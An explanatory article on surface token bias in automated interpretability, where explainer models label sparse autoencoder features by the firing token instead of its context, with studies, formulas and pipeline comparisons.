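# Surface token bias in language-model explanations of network features

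## What does it mean for a label to name the token instead of the context?

Surface token bias is an error in automated interpretability, the practice of using one language model to describe the inner parts of another. The first model writes a short label for each part, which should describe the kind of text that makes the part respond. Often the label names only the word on which the part responds and omits the surrounding text that determines whether it responds. For example, a part that responds to "stop" only in "don't stop" gets the label "the word stop".

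Researchers use language models for this work because there is too much of it for people. GPT-2, released by OpenAI in 2019, is tiny by current standards but has hundreds of thousands of parts to describe, and newer models have many millions.

### Tokens, activations and features

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which can be words, parts of words, punctuation marks or spaces. For every token, the model keeps a long list of numbers called a vector, which at first holds little more than the token's identity. The model's layers then add to that vector in turn, using attention heads and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). Attention heads move information between positions. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a head as reading from the vector of one token and writing to the vector of another. An MLP consists of neurons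 and works on one position at a time.

In the phrase "don't stop", the vector for "stop" enters the network with no information about the word before it. An attention head can then copy information about "don't" to the position of "stop", where a neuron further up can respond to the combination. As Elhage and colleagues point out, a model with no layers can only predict the next token from the current one, so it learns little beyond pairs such as "Barack" and "Obama". One layer can be enough to change this. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) reports first-layer neurons in the smallest version of GPT-2 whose firing depends on the surrounding text, including one that distinguishes Commonwealth from American English.

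The activation of a neuron is the number that tells how strongly it fires on a given token. Neurons make awkward units to describe, because many of them fire on unrelated things. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, found one in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Their remedy was a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, small network that rewrites the model's internal activity as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. For the activity *x* at one token, the sum is

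*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁(*x*)*d*₁ + *f*₂(*x*)*d*₂ + …

Each *d* is a fixed direction in the space of possible activity, *b* is a constant, and each *f*(*x*) is the activation of one dictionary item, which is never negative. Training rewards a sum close to *x* and penalises large activations, so nearly all the items stay at zero on any given token. The items are the SAE's features, though "feature" can also mean a single neuron when a neuron is being labelled. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on a layer of 512 neurons. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4.

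The activation *f*(*x*) depends only on the activity at a single position, so the SAE has no access to the neighbouring words. If a feature fires on "stop" only after "don't", attention has already written something about "don't" into *x*.

### How a feature gets its label

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (*Language models can explain neurons in language models*, 2023) built the first labelling pipeline of this kind at OpenAI, using GPT-4 to label the neurons of GPT-2.

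Such a pipeline first runs the model under study over a large body of text and records where each feature fires. The passages where a feature fires are its activating examples. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) report in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of university class notes, that OpenAI's version used 50,000 passages and sent the 20 with the strongest firing to the next step.

The pipeline then marks the tokens on which the feature fired. OpenAI's version listed each token beside its activation, while later ones tend to show the whole passage with brackets around the firing tokens. In an illustration from a July 2024 post by the research group EleutherAI, the brackets enclose "over the moon" in one passage, "till the cows come home" in the next and "than meets the eye" in a third. A language model, called the explainer, receives the marked passages with an instruction to describe what they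 share. "Idioms" would be a good label here.

The last step is to grade the label. Another language model, the scorer, uses the label to predict where the feature fires in further text. The score is higher the more closely these predictions match the feature's actual firing. In its first results, OpenAI published labels for all 307,200 neurons and reported that the vast majority scored badly. A little over 1,000 reached 0.8, where 1 would be a perfect match.

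SAE features now go through the same steps in much larger numbers. *Automating interpretability with agents*, by Parkhamchuk and Payne, calls Delphi, EleutherAI's open-source library, the current standard. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) describe its pipeline in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They recorded feature activations over 10 million tokens and showed the explainer 40 activating examples per feature, each 32 tokens long. This cost about $200 per million features. Many people see the resulting labels on Neuronpedia, a public website that began in summer 2023 as a reference for GPT-2's neurons, using OpenAI's data. Its founder, Lin (2025), reports in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* that it held more than 50 million labels by March 2025.

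### The "don't stop" feature

The best-known example of a label that misses the context dates from the OpenAI project that introduced the pipeline. Leo Gao, a member of the team, found a neuron that fires at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". In their list of contributions, Bills and colleagues credit him with finding the neuron and with first noticing that the labels were too broad. A year later, Gao and colleagues used the case as a warning, because a label that covers every "stop" still scores highly.

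A label that names the token instead of the context can have high recall but low precision. Recall is the share of a feature's real firings that the label predicts, and precision is the share of the predicted firings that are real. Suppose a text contains "stop" 100 times and the feature fires on ten of them, always after "don't" or "can't". The label "the word stop" predicts all ten, so its recall is perfect. It also predicts 90 firings that never happen, so its precision is 10%. A label can also be too narrow. EleutherAI, which uses "won't" instead of "can't" in its version of the example, describes a label that covers "stop" only after "don't". Nearly everything this label predicts is real, but it misses the other firings.

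Bricken and colleagues found so many features of this type in their one-layer model that they called the volume striking. One fires on "the" in mathematical writing and makes the model more likely to continue with "denominator", "remainder" or "theorem". A larger dictionary contained a version for machine-learning text, which favours "dataset" and "classifier". In another of their dictionaries, more than a hundred features respond mainly to "the", each in a different context. If an explainer labelled all of them "the", it would name the right token each time, but a reader could not tell the features apart. Gao and colleagues expect this problem to get worse as dictionaries grow, since larger dictionaries contain rarer and more specific features.

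### Two opposite errors

The "don't stop" neuron and the mathematical "the" are context-dependent features because whether they fire on a token depends on the text around it. A token-bound feature fires on particular tokens whatever surrounds them. A token label names only a word or string. Surface token bias is the tendency of explainers to give token labels to context-dependent features. Researchers usually discuss it as part of the wider problem of overly broad labels.

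This also happens with recent models. The blog post *Not all features are created equal* applies Neuronpedia's labelling method to features of Gemma 3, an open model from Google. One feature fires in passages about big O notation, which computer scientists use to describe how an algorithm's running time grows, and the method labelled it "O". Another fires on the slash in "coffee/tea" but not on slashes in general, and the method labelled it "or".

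The reverse error is to give a token-bound feature a concept label, which names a meaning or topic. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) describes a feature that Neuronpedia labels "lasting, enduring, eternal states". In the feature's top examples, the strongest firing is always on the word "forever", in all sorts of contexts, although the label would lead one to expect firings on "permanent" or "undying" too. This case is only suggestive, because top examples cannot rule out weaker firings on related words.

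Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) checked this more directly in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, using Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. They took a feature labeled "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences" and wrote a passage that mentions exposure to loud noise, exposure to new ideas and the exposure setting on a camera. The feature fired on "exposure" in all three places. This is only one passage, and they leave open whether the label is at fault or the feature itself combines several concepts. In either case, the label omits the photographic sense of the word.

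Crossing the two kinds of feature with the two kinds of label gives four cases.

| | Token label | Label that states a context or concept |
|---|---|---|
| **Context-dependent feature** | Surface token bias: "stop", for a feature that fires only in "don't stop" and "can't stop" | A fit, if the context is the right one: "'the' in mathematical writing" |
| **Token-bound feature** | A fit: "forever", for a feature that fires on that word in any context | The opposite error: "lasting, enduring, eternal states", for the same feature |

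*Not all features are created equal* tested the condition in the upper right cell on the big O feature, using a second labelling method that gave the explainer only the letter O from each example. The explainer answered "exclamations of surprise or uncertainty". Some features don't fit neatly into one row. The mathematical "the" feature fires most strongly on "the", but also on words such as "special" and "this" when a noun phrase is about to follow.

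### What the errors do to someone who relies on labels

OpenAI hoped that labels would eventually help people find safety problems in its largest models, before and after release. An auditor would probably start with a search, and Neuronpedia offers one that compares the user's query with the text of the labels. Surface token bias hides relevant features from this kind of search. An auditor who wants every feature involved in reasoning about algorithms should see the big O feature, but its label, "O", has little in common with a query about algorithms. The results would not show that a feature is missing. If the auditor finds the feature another way, the label suggests that it fires on any capital O, so it does not seem worth studying.

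When a token-bound feature has a concept label, an auditor searching for the concept will find the feature, but problems arise when they use it. If the auditor uses the "exposure to hazards" feature as an alarm for dangerous content, it will go off at advice on photographing sunsets, and it may well miss a chemical leak if the text never uses the word "exposure". Attempts to change the model's behaviour through the feature have the same problem. When Ronge and colleagues suppressed this feature, they also suppressed "exposure" in writing about photography.

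Even labels with high scores mispredict many firings. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) examined the top 0.6% of neurons by GPT-4's own grading and found a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.50. About a third of the firings that these labels predicted did not occur, and the labels missed half of the real firings. These figures combine every kind of labelling mistake, so the share that comes from confusing token and context can't be determined from them.

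The wording of a label reveals little about whether a feature follows a topic or a token. Ronge and colleagues describe two coffee features in Llama 3.1. The one in layer 18, labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms", fires on coffee vocabulary in English, German and Japanese. The one in layer 29, labeled "references to coffee", fires on the string "coff", including in "coffin". An auditor searching for coffee could not tell from the labels which of the two follows the topic.

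## How many features really do depend on the token alone?

A token label is correct for a feature that depends on the token alone, so judging how often explainers are wrong requires knowing how common such features are.

There is no agreed figure. Two groups studied the same set of SAEs for the smallest version of GPT-2. One found that about 0.1% of all the features respond to a single word, while the other found that 76% of the features in a middle layer fire on some token with no context at all. Both numbers can be right because the tests measure different things. The studies agree more closely about depth, finding that token-bound features are most common in early layers.

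### Counts in GPT-2

The oldest test dates from the first labelling project. Bills and colleagues built a table for each neuron and used it to predict the neuron's firing:

predicted activation on token *t* = average activation over all occurrences of *t*

The token lookup baseline predicts a neuron's activation from a table of its average activation on each token. The table gives "stop" the same value in every sentence, so it works well for a token-bound neuron and fails for the "don't stop" neuron. For a second baseline, GPT-4 wrote a label from the top entries of the table. Atkinson and Feucht describe both baselines and note that GPT-4's labels score lower for neurons in deeper layers. Those neurons may depend more on context, or they may be harder to describe. The table also helped the team find neurons that respond to context, since a neuron whose activation differs from its token averages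 must be responding to something besides the token. One team member found neurons for similes by comparing neurons with the token baselines.

A table of averages can make a neuron that depends on context look as if it follows the token alone, because tokens in ordinary text appear in their usual contexts. In 2024, EleutherAI used scrambled sentences to separate the two. The researchers took a random sample of 1,000 SAE features from the odd-numbered layers of GPT-2 and kept those with twenty or fewer distinct tokens among the top 80% of their activations. For each of these tokens, they made two scrambled sentences by placing it among 19 tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary. A feature's score is the share of its scrambled sentences in which it still fires.

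Sentences of random words have no syntax, topic or meaning, so a feature that fires in more than 90% of them evidently needs none of these. EleutherAI found that a substantial portion of the features in the earlier layers are context-independent in this way. When it applied the same filter to the preceding token, which should catch features that fire after particular words, it found only a handful. Less than 0.1% of the features in any layer responded to position in the text.

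The test wrongly includes some features and excludes others. Any activation above zero counts, so a feature passes even if it fires at a fraction of its usual strength. Scrambling also can't reveal that a feature fires on a token by default but not in certain contexts. The test misses some features that do depend on the token alone because its filter removes those with long lists of tokens, such as one that fires on any number.

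Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, went further and removed the context altogether. They ran GPT-2 on single tokens, preceded only by the marker that opens a text. In layer 8, 76% of the features fired on at least one token. This is a weak test of whether a feature depends on the token alone, because a feature for the whole topic of coffee would presumably fire on "coffee" by itself. They estimate that between 35% and 45% of features mainly serve to reconstruct common single tokens, and that almost 70% mainly serve to reconstruct common pairs of tokens. A feature for a pair depends on context in the sense used here, but only on a single word of it. The "don't stop" neuron is close to this type, and its label would need only one more word to be right.

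### The strictest count

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, looked for features devoted to one word. They examined the 20 strongest firings of each feature and set three conditions:

- The same word, ignoring capitals, fills at least 60% of the 20 places.
- The strongest activation *v*₁ stands well clear of the second, *v*₂, with (*v*₁ − *v*₂)/*v*₁ at least 0.3.
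- The token is a complete word, not a fragment.

In GPT-2, 364 features met all three criteria, or 0.12% of the 294,912 features across all twelve layers. Cho and colleagues report 1.48% because they divide by 24,576, the size of a single layer's dictionary. Layer 0 holds 91% of the 364, which leaves about 33 in the other eleven layers.

The count depends heavily on the conditions. Dropping the whole-word condition raises it from 364 to 4,227, so most candidates fire on something other than a complete word. Loosening the thresholds too raises it to 7,171, while keeping the whole-word condition and tightening the thresholds lowers it to 148.

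Layer 0 provides a check on the method. Cho and colleagues say token-bound features are concentrated there because attention has not yet moved anything between positions. If so, every feature in layer 0 must depend only on the token and its position. The strict count finds about 330 out of 24,576, so it misses nearly all the token-bound features in the one layer where the right answer is known. Some of the missed features presumably fire on groups of tokens or on fragments. The second condition also excludes the clearest cases, because a feature that fires equally strongly on "forever" every time has a gap near zero.

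By the same measure, the figure falls to 0.47% in Gemma 2 2B, 0.14% in Gemma 2 9B, and nearly zero in Llama 3.1 8B. The SAEs differ along with the models, so the lower figures in larger models may not be due to model size. Cho and colleagues attribute the near-zero result for Llama to a conversion step that changed the pattern of activations. When they instead compared each feature's direction with the model's token vectors, they found 2,872 single-token features in the same SAEs.

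They also checked Neuronpedia's labels for these features. The label contains the feature's top token for 64% of the single-token features and 8% of the others. Labels that quote the token therefore seem fairly rare on other features in GPT-2, although a label such as "definite articles" also identifies a token without quoting it.

### Concentration by layer

A simpler way to compare layers is to measure how much of a feature's firing falls on a few tokens. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, did this to find the layers where features for reasoning were most likely to exist. Let *p*(*t*) be the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token *t*. They computed two numbers:

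token concentration ratio = sum of *p*(*t*) over the feature's 30 most activating tokens

activation entropy = −Σ *p*(*t*) log *p*(*t*), rescaled to run from 0 to 1

A feature that fires only on "forever" has a concentration of 1 and an entropy of 0. A feature that spreads its activation evenly over 300 tokens has a concentration of 0.1 and a much higher entropy.

In Gemma 3 4B, on worked solutions to mathematics problems, the middle layers have the lowest concentration and the highest entropy. Early and late layers depend more on particular tokens. Ma and colleagues saw similar trends in their other models. They adopt the usual explanation that early layers process words and late layers prepare the prediction of the next token.

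They also measured concentration in features that fire more on reasoning than on ordinary web text, taking the top 100 for each combination of model, layer and dataset. Depending on the combination, between 30% and 78% of these features had a concentration above 0.5. Much of that variation comes from the choice of text. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 12B, the share was 30% on the mathematics problems and 73% on a set of general questions, with a separate top 100 chosen for each.

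However, a feature with high concentration is not necessarily token-bound. The "don't stop" neuron activates on "stop", so its concentration is close to 1, as is that of a feature that fires on "the" only in mathematical writing. The ratio leaves out the occurrences of "stop" on which the neuron does not fire. Including them requires varying the context, as Ma and colleagues later did by inserting tokens into unrelated text.

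### How much of the text influences a firing

Lin, Sondhi and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality*, proposed a measure in August 2026 that looks at the context directly. Take a passage of 128 tokens that ends where the feature fires. Let *z* be the activation at the last token and *x*ₜ the input vector of the token at position *t*. The calculation has three steps:

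*J*(*t*) = ‖∂*z*/∂*x*ₜ‖²

*p*(*t*) = *J*(*t*) / Σ *J*

*H* = −Σ *p*(*t*) log₂ *p*(*t*)

*J*(*t*) is the influence of position *t*, meaning how sharply the activation would change if the vector there changed slightly. Dividing by the sum turns the influences into shares, and *H* is the entropy of those shares in bits. Lin and colleagues average *H* over the feature's 32 strongest firings and call the result feature nonlocality. The value is 0 if all the influence comes from one position and 7 if 128 positions contribute equally. In general, *H* bits correspond to 2 to the power *H* equally influential positions.

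In layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, a feature labelled "references to individuals named Robert" has a nonlocality of 0.98 bits, equivalent to about two positions. Another, labelled "conditional language and uncertainty expressions", has a nonlocality of 5.09 bits, or about 34 positions. A third has nearly the same label as the second, "conditional language indicating possibility or potential outcomes", but a nonlocality of only 1.44 bits, or fewer than three positions, so it probably responds to a short phrase.

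Nonlocality rises through the first half of the network and levels off around layers 13 to 16 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B. Lin and colleagues found the same shape in Llama and Qwen models. Unlike token concentration, nonlocality does not return to its early-layer level near the end of the network. If both patterns hold within one model, late layers contain many features that fire on few tokens but depend on a wide stretch of text. These features are the most likely to get a wrong token label. This is still a guess, because the two measurements come from different models and different samples of features.

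To test the measure, Lin and colleagues repeated the token insertions on a reasoning model from DeepSeek and sorted its features into token-driven and context-dependent ones. When one feature of each type was picked at random, the context-dependent one had the higher nonlocality 73% to 84% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But the averages are close even in the layer with the best separation, at 4.19 bits for token-driven features and 4.71 for context-dependent ones. So even the token-driven features draw on the equivalent of 18 positions, probably because the token is enough to make such a feature fire but the context still affects how strongly it fires.

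Low nonlocality can also mislead, because a feature can have it and still depend on more than the token. Lin and colleagues examined 25 features that an earlier project had selected as a defence against jailbreaks, prompts that wrap a harmful request in other text to get past a model's safeguards. Twenty-one had zero nonlocality because they fire almost exclusively on the first token of a bare request. They don't fire on the same tokens inside a wrapper, so they depend on position, and a token label for them would be wrong.

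### A test for surface rules

In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimated how many features stand for something beyond the surface of the text. They drew 1,000 features at random from the 65,536 in an SAE trained on layer 21 of Qwen3.5 9B, an open Chinese model. For each feature, they collected ten passages where it fires strongly, all from different documents. A feature passed the blinded test if at least six of the ten passages shared a stable meaning or function and no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase or a punctuation pattern, was enough to explain the firing.

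Only 17.2% passed. The other 82.8% do not necessarily depend on the token alone, since features with no clear pattern also fail. Because the ten passages all contain strong firings, a rule can fit all ten and still be wrong elsewhere. For example, the rule "the word the" would fit ten firings of the mathematical "the" feature.

Wang and colleagues also trained an SAE on activity averaged over chunks of 32 to 512 tokens instead of on single tokens, keeping the model, layer, text and dictionary size the same. In that SAE, 34.8% of the features passed. The number of surface features therefore depends on how researchers build the SAE as well as on what the language model represents.

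### Why sparse dictionaries may favour token cues

Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical reason. They model the activity during a passage of reasoning as a vector with two parts:

*h* = *a*·*v*₁ + *b*·*g*

The direction *v*₁ stands for a cue that recurs in such passages, like the word "wait", and *a* is its size. The second part stands for everything that varies between passages of the same kind, including the phrasing and the order of the steps. It is random and spreads evenly over *k* − 1 further directions, all at right angles to each other and to *v*₁. Its energy (squared length) averages *b*² whatever the value of *k*.

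Now suppose the SAE's dictionary contains exactly these *k* directions, as the columns of a matrix *W*. The sparse code *z* is the list of activations that minimises

‖*h* − *Wz*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty of λ per unit of activation. Since the directions are at right angles, each can be solved separately. For a component of size *x*, the *z* that minimises (*x* − *z*)² + λ|*z*| is *x* shrunk towards zero by λ/2. If the component is smaller than λ/2, *z* is zero.

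The cue loses λ/2 once and survives as *a* − λ/2, provided that *a* is larger than λ/2. The rest fares worse, because its energy is divided among *k* − 1 components with a typical size of only *b*/√(*k* − 1). Measured in units of that size, the threshold is

*u* = (λ/2) ÷ (*b*/√(*k* − 1)) = λ√(*k* − 1)/(2*b*)

With more directions, each component gets smaller and fewer of them clear the threshold. For normally distributed components, the average energy that survives is

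2*b*²[(1 + *u*²)(1 − Φ(*u*)) − *u*φ(*u*)] ≤ *b*²·2φ(*u*)/*u*

Here φ is the standard normal density and Φ is its cumulative distribution. The standard inequality 1 − Φ(*u*) ≤ φ(*u*)/*u* turns the square bracket into φ(*u*)/*u*, which gives the bound on the right. Because φ(*u*) shrinks like exp(−*u*²/2), the surviving share falls exponentially with the number of directions.

In this example, λ/*b* = 0.5, so *u* is a quarter of √(*k* − 1), and the cue has the same energy as the rest (*a* = *b*).

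| Directions in the varied part (*k* − 1) | *u* | Bound on its surviving energy | Exact value | Surviving energy of the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 48% | 15% | 56% |
| 36 | 1.5 | 17% | 4.6% | 56% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.4% | 0.24% | 56% |

The cue and the rest start with equal energy, but at 100 directions almost only the cue is left. A feature for the cue would then separate reasoning from other text quite well without representing any reasoning.

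Many recent SAEs keep only the *K* largest activations instead of applying a penalty λ. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for these. The share of the varied part that survives is at most *K*/(*k* − 1) × (2 ln(2(*k* − 1)) + 2), which is about 17% for *K* = 10 and 1,000 directions. The cue survives whole unless at least *K* other components exceed it. This fits a comparison by Cho and colleagues of eight SAE designs in one middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, where the choice of sparsity rule made little difference and between 0.92% and 0.99% of features were single-token.

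The model is highly idealised, and Ma and colleagues present it as motivation for their experiments. Real dictionaries have far more features than dimensions, so the directions overlap. A real SAE also learns its dictionary during training and computes its activations in a single pass, without solving for the best code. The most important assumption is probably that the varied part is spread evenly. If most of the variation lay along a few directions, much more of it would survive.

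Mathematically, *v*₁ can also be any signal that stays the same from passage to passage, not just a token. "This is mathematical writing" could be one such signal. The theorem explains why sparse codes keep simple, stable signals. Token identity is an obvious candidate, but a stable context should be kept equally well. Bricken and colleagues found many context-specific "the" features, which suggests that it often is.

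Dooms and Wilhelm have a different explanation, based on the training data. An SAE learns by reducing its average error, and short sequences of tokens dominate the average. In a standard web corpus, many of them are more than a million times as common as an arbitrary sequence of the same length. Nearby words also determine most of the activity. In the smallest GPT-2, for example, the last three tokens alone usually produce a vector close to the one for the full text. An SAE therefore reduces its error most by memorising common words and phrases. Consistent with this, the SAEs they examined reconstruct frequent tokens more accurately than rare ones.

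Dooms and Wilhelm tested the idea by giving the SAE a separate table with one fixed vector per token, so that the features no longer had to supply the part that depends on the token alone. In the resulting SAEs, fewer than 5% of the features responded to any single token. They also rated 20 features from each SAE blind, on a scale from 1 for single tokens to 5 for deep meaning. With the table, the average rose from 1.1 to 2.9 for one design and from 1.7 to 3.0 for another. The samples are small, and Dooms and Wilhelm caution against reading much into the ratings.

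Dictionary size also matters. Dooms and Wilhelm found that features in small SAEs respond to many different tokens, while those in large SAEs respond to only one or a few. A larger dictionary thus appears to add features that a token label describes correctly, along with the more specific features that Gao and colleagues expect. No one has measured which kind grows faster with dictionary size.

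## Why does an explainer settle on the marked token?

An explainer receives passages of text, marks on the tokens where the feature fired, and an instruction. Any of these can bias its label towards the marked token. Researchers have varied all of them, but mostly compared overall scores instead of counting the labels that name only a token. Several plausible causes of surface token bias are therefore supported only by argument.

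### The mark shows where the feature fires

When the "don't stop" neuron fires, the activation is recorded at "stop", so that token gets the mark. The activation is a single number and does not show that attention brought in information about "don't". The passage given to the explainer includes "don't", but nothing indicates that this word matters more than the others nearby.

In EleutherAI's idiom example, the marks cover each whole idiom. If the feature fired only at the end of each idiom, the marks would fall on "moon", "home" and "eye", and an explainer could easily look for something those three nouns have in common.

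These pipelines mark where a feature fires, but not what causes it to fire. This may lead explainers to write token labels, but testing that requires comparing the same explainer's labels with and without marks on the relevant context, which some newer methods add.

### Lists, marks and bare phrases

Not every explainer receives a token list like OpenAI's or marked text like Delphi's. Some researchers show the plain text and repeat the firing tokens in a list underneath, and others drop the passage and show only short phrases. For a passage with the words "please don't stop now", the formats would look roughly like this, with an invented activation of 8:

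| Format | What the explainer sees |
|---|---|
| Token list | please 0, don't 0, stop 8, now 0, each on its own line |
| Marked text | please don't «stop» now |
| Text followed by a list | please don't stop now, and then separately: stop |
| Bare phrases | please don't stop; don't stop now |

The token list looks the least helpful for understanding context because it breaks up the sentence and puts a zero next to the crucial word, "don't".

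In *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) tested whether more natural formats give better labels. They compared OpenAI's list with four alternatives: brackets around the strongly activating tokens, plain text followed by a list of those tokens, and two combinations of brackets and list. With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, all four beat the original. The average score, a correlation between predicted and real activations, rose from 0.172 to 0.189 with brackets and to 0.212 with text followed by a list. Five of the researchers also rated labels from 1 to 5 without knowing which format produced them. Labels from the original list averaged 3.5, compared with 4.1 for brackets and 4.3 for text followed by a list. With GPT-4 as the explainer, the differences between formats were no longer significant on either measure.

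This experiment provides little evidence about token labels specifically. GPT-3.5 did best with the format that separates the firing tokens from their context, which would probably encourage token labels. The format may have scored well for that reason, since labels that name only the token also score well. The ratings don't rule this out, because the raters compared labels with displays of the neuron's activations, where a token label can also look right. The GPT-4 result does suggest that format matters less with a stronger explainer, and today's explainers are much stronger than GPT-4.

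Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining black box text modules in natural language with language models*, removed the passage altogether. Their method, Summarize and Score (SASC), runs the three-word phrases in a body of text through a neuron or other unit. It picks 30 at random from the 50 phrases with the strongest response and gives them to GPT-3, which proposes five labels. For each label, GPT-3 then writes ten sentences that fit it and ten that do not. The label's score is

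(average response to fitting sentences − average response to other sentences) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the unit's responses to the original phrases. SASC keeps the label with the highest score.

The phrases carry no marks, which could make the "don't stop" neuron easier to explain. Its strongest phrases would contain "don't stop" or "can't stop" with "stop" unmarked, so GPT-3 might well notice the whole expression. The mathematical "the" would be harder to explain, because three words are seldom enough to identify a text as mathematical, and the feature might not fire on such short phrases.

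SASC tends to guess at a meaning when it misses the context. Singh and colleagues compared its labels with human labels for features of BERT, an early language model from Google. People described one feature as a "repetitive structure detector", while SASC labeled it "versions or translations". They described another as consecutive years in the names of football seasons, while SASC labeled it "specific dates or months". The human labels aren't necessarily right, and SASC's scored higher for 61% of the features. But the pattern fits the earlier experiment with the big O feature, in which an explainer that saw only the letter wrote about exclamations of surprise. An explainer without context may be more likely to invent a concept than to name the token.

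Atkinson and Feucht say that SASC's success depends a lot on the length of the phrases, but the measured effect is small. On 54 artificial units with known answers, SASC found the right label 88% of the time with three-word phrases and 82% with two-word phrases. These units respond to properties such as being about mathematics or sport, which a short phrase can often reveal. One exception was a unit for ungrammatical text, which SASC labelled "language". Singh and colleagues suggest that some failures occur because short phrases can't capture the pattern.

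### The wording of the instruction

Delphi's prompt refers to the marked tokens as "special words" and contains instructions to write a concise description and to summarise patterns instead of giving examples of important tokens. The second instruction should make token labels less likely.

In an optional version, the explainer reasons in steps before it answers. It lists up to five of the marked words and looks for a pattern among them, then considers what the passages have in common, including the words around the marks, and then writes the label. If every marked word is "stop", the first step already produces a pattern, which leaves little reason to look for another. The worked example in the prompt may make this worse, because it uses the idioms and its entry for the surrounding tokens is "No interesting patterns". An earlier version of the steps was more balanced at the start because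 it had the explainer list both activating and contextual tokens.

EleutherAI hoped the steps would reveal relations between tokens and context. Instead, Llama 3 70B focused on irrelevant details and wrote vague labels. Paulo and colleagues later found almost no effect with Llama 3.1 70B. They tested how well a scorer could use the labels, once on marked tokens and once on whole passages, and the steps changed median accuracy by no more than 0.01 on either test. A third score, which compares the meaning of the label with that of the passage, fell from 0.68 to 0.65. Labels that contained less about the context would be expected to lower this score, but scores vary between individual features by far more than 0.03.

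EleutherAI also tried showing the explainer how strongly each token activated the feature, and which tokens the feature makes the model more likely to produce next, but neither improved the scores significantly. Better explainers may not be enough, since human labels for 100 features did no better than those of Llama 3.1 70B on the two accuracy tests. The scores could be limited by the evidence explainers are given or by the tests themselves.

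*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a prompt that puts more emphasis on the marked token. A crosscoder is a relative of the SAE that uses one dictionary for several layers. The paper's crosscoder covers a tiny model trained on children's stories. The explainer, GPT-4o, was told to "focus on the special words" and find patterns in how they are used. One sample answer in the prompt was a label for the token "er" at the end of comparative adjectives describing size.

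Many of the resulting labels name a token and then a context, such as "The token 'to' following a verb expressing desire or intention", so the emphasis on special words doesn't prevent GPT-4o from mentioning context. But the context often excludes very little. One label describes "to" before verbs that indicate "actions or intentions", which covers practically every infinitive. Others restrict a word like "liked" or "and" to "narrative contexts", although the model's training text consists of stories. Such labels predict nearly the same firings as labels that name only the token, even though they look more informative.

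Using these labels, GPT-4o still correctly identified about 90% of both the firing and the non-firing tokens. However, the non-firing tokens were selected at random, so they would seldom include the feature's own word in a different context.

Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, took the opposite approach and asked about context in the prompt. They studied a LoRA, a small trained addition to a model, that had taught a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason at length. Each part of the LoRA produces one number per token, so they could label it like a neuron. They also trained an SAE on all these numbers together. In the prompt, they told the explainer that the surrounding words may matter. If a feature always fires on the same token, the explainer must note this and state whether the feature represents the token "in some specific context".

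Ward and colleagues' published examples include "Fires on 'closed' in mathematical topology contexts" and "Firing on 'is' as an equality indicator in mathematical definitions". Both labels state a context that rules out many ordinary uses of the word. But the examples are hand-picked, and the text came from solutions to reasoning problems, many of them mathematical. Checking the first label would require testing whether the feature also fires on "closed" in a phrase like "a closed door". Ward and colleagues suspect that automatic labels often miss what a feature does.

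Neither project tested its prompt with and without the relevant instruction. They also used different explainers, models and texts, so comparing their labels can't isolate the effect of the prompt wording.

### The choice of examples

The pipelines also differ in how much the explainer gets to see.

| Pipeline | Examples of firing | Text in each example | Examples of non-firing | Length of the label |
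|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, as Lee and colleagues describe it | The 5 strongest | 64 tokens | None | Short |
| SASC | 30 of the 50 strongest phrases | 3 words | None | Short |
| Delphi | 40 | 32 tokens | None | "Short and concise" |
| LoRA | The 64 strongest | A passage | None | At most 10 words |
| Crosscoder | The 10 strongest | 5 tokens on each side | 15 | Under 20 words |

Without examples of non-firing, an explainer never sees a "stop" on which the neuron stays silent. "The word 'stop'" and "'stop' after 'don't' or 'can't'" then both fit everything in front of it. The examples do contain a clue, however. Suppose one "stop" in ten follows "don't" or "can't". If the neuron fired on every "stop", the probability that five random firings all follow one of these words would be

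0.1⁵ = 0.00001

or one in 100,000. An explainer that took this into account would reject the token label. Missing counterexamples make the right label harder to find, but they don't hide it.

This reasoning breaks down when the pipeline shows only the strongest firings, because they are not a random sample. Suppose a neuron fires on every "stop" but slightly more strongly after "don't". Its top examples might all contain "don't stop", and even an explainer that reasoned well would wrongly conclude that the neuron fires on "stop" only after "don't".

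When EleutherAI showed an explainer only the top-activating examples, its labels were narrow and failed to describe weaker firings. Examples from the whole range of activations gave better scores. Paulo and colleagues found the same with Gemma 2 9B, though the gain was modest. Sampling from every level of activation raised the median accuracy from 0.73 to 0.77 on marked tokens and from 0.72 to 0.74 on whole passages. Using 40 examples instead of ten had a similar effect, and using 60 gave no further gain.

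Two of their cases show that wider sampling can move a label in either direction. For one feature, the top examples led to a label about buffers, in the sense of things that separate or protect. Examples from the whole range added "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. The feature evidently responds at least in part to the string "buff", and the label from the top examples missed this. With the broader label, accuracy on marked tokens rose from 0.80 to 0.95.

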